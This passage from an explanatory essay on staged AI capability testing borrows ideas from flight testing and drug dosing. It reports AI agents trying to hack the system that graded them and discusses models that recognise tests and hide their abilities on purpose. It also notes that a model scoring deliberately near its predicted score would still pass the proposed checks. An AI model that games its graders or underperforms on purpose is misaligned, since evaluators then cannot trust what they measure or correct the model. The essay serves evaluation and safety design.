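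A harder problem is that an AI model, unlike steel or a tumour, may behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a more advanced model might recognise a test and hide its abilities, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as their loss falls. According to Amodei, in the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a swarm of agents tried to hack into the system grading their performance.

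Flight testers face a milder version of the problem when they shake an aircraft too weakly, which they fix by shaking it harder. Developers can similarly train a copy of the model to do its best on the dangerous task. Larsen and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could use such training to bring out abilities a company had deliberately hidden.

The uprate rule can help too if the developer also sets a lower limit. In the hacking example, staff expected a score of 18% at level 16. If the model scored 2%, they should investigate before going on, just as they would if the score were too high, even though a low score looks reassuring. A model that deliberately scored close to the prediction would still pass, so these checks make deception harder but don't rule it out.

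The last difficulty is that a developer may be unable to undo a step. It can delete its own copy of a model, but not copies that have been stolen or that thousands of people have downloaded. A patient can't return a dose either, but a bad dose usually harms only a few patients who agreed to take the risk, while a stolen model could harm people who never agreed to it.

This is a reason to change the order of work as well as the size of the steps. Anthropic's first policy required stronger protection against theft before the company trained a model at its next safety level, instead of after tests had shown that the model was dangerous. A developer following that approach would secure each model for the highest level it might reach by the next assessment. If the threshold were 100, staff would need the stronger security before leaving level 64, with either fourfold steps or doublings. If the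 threshold might be as low as 20, they would need it before leaving level 16. Releasing the weights to the public is a separate step that cannot be reversed, whatever later tests show, so a developer should first account for years of future improvements.
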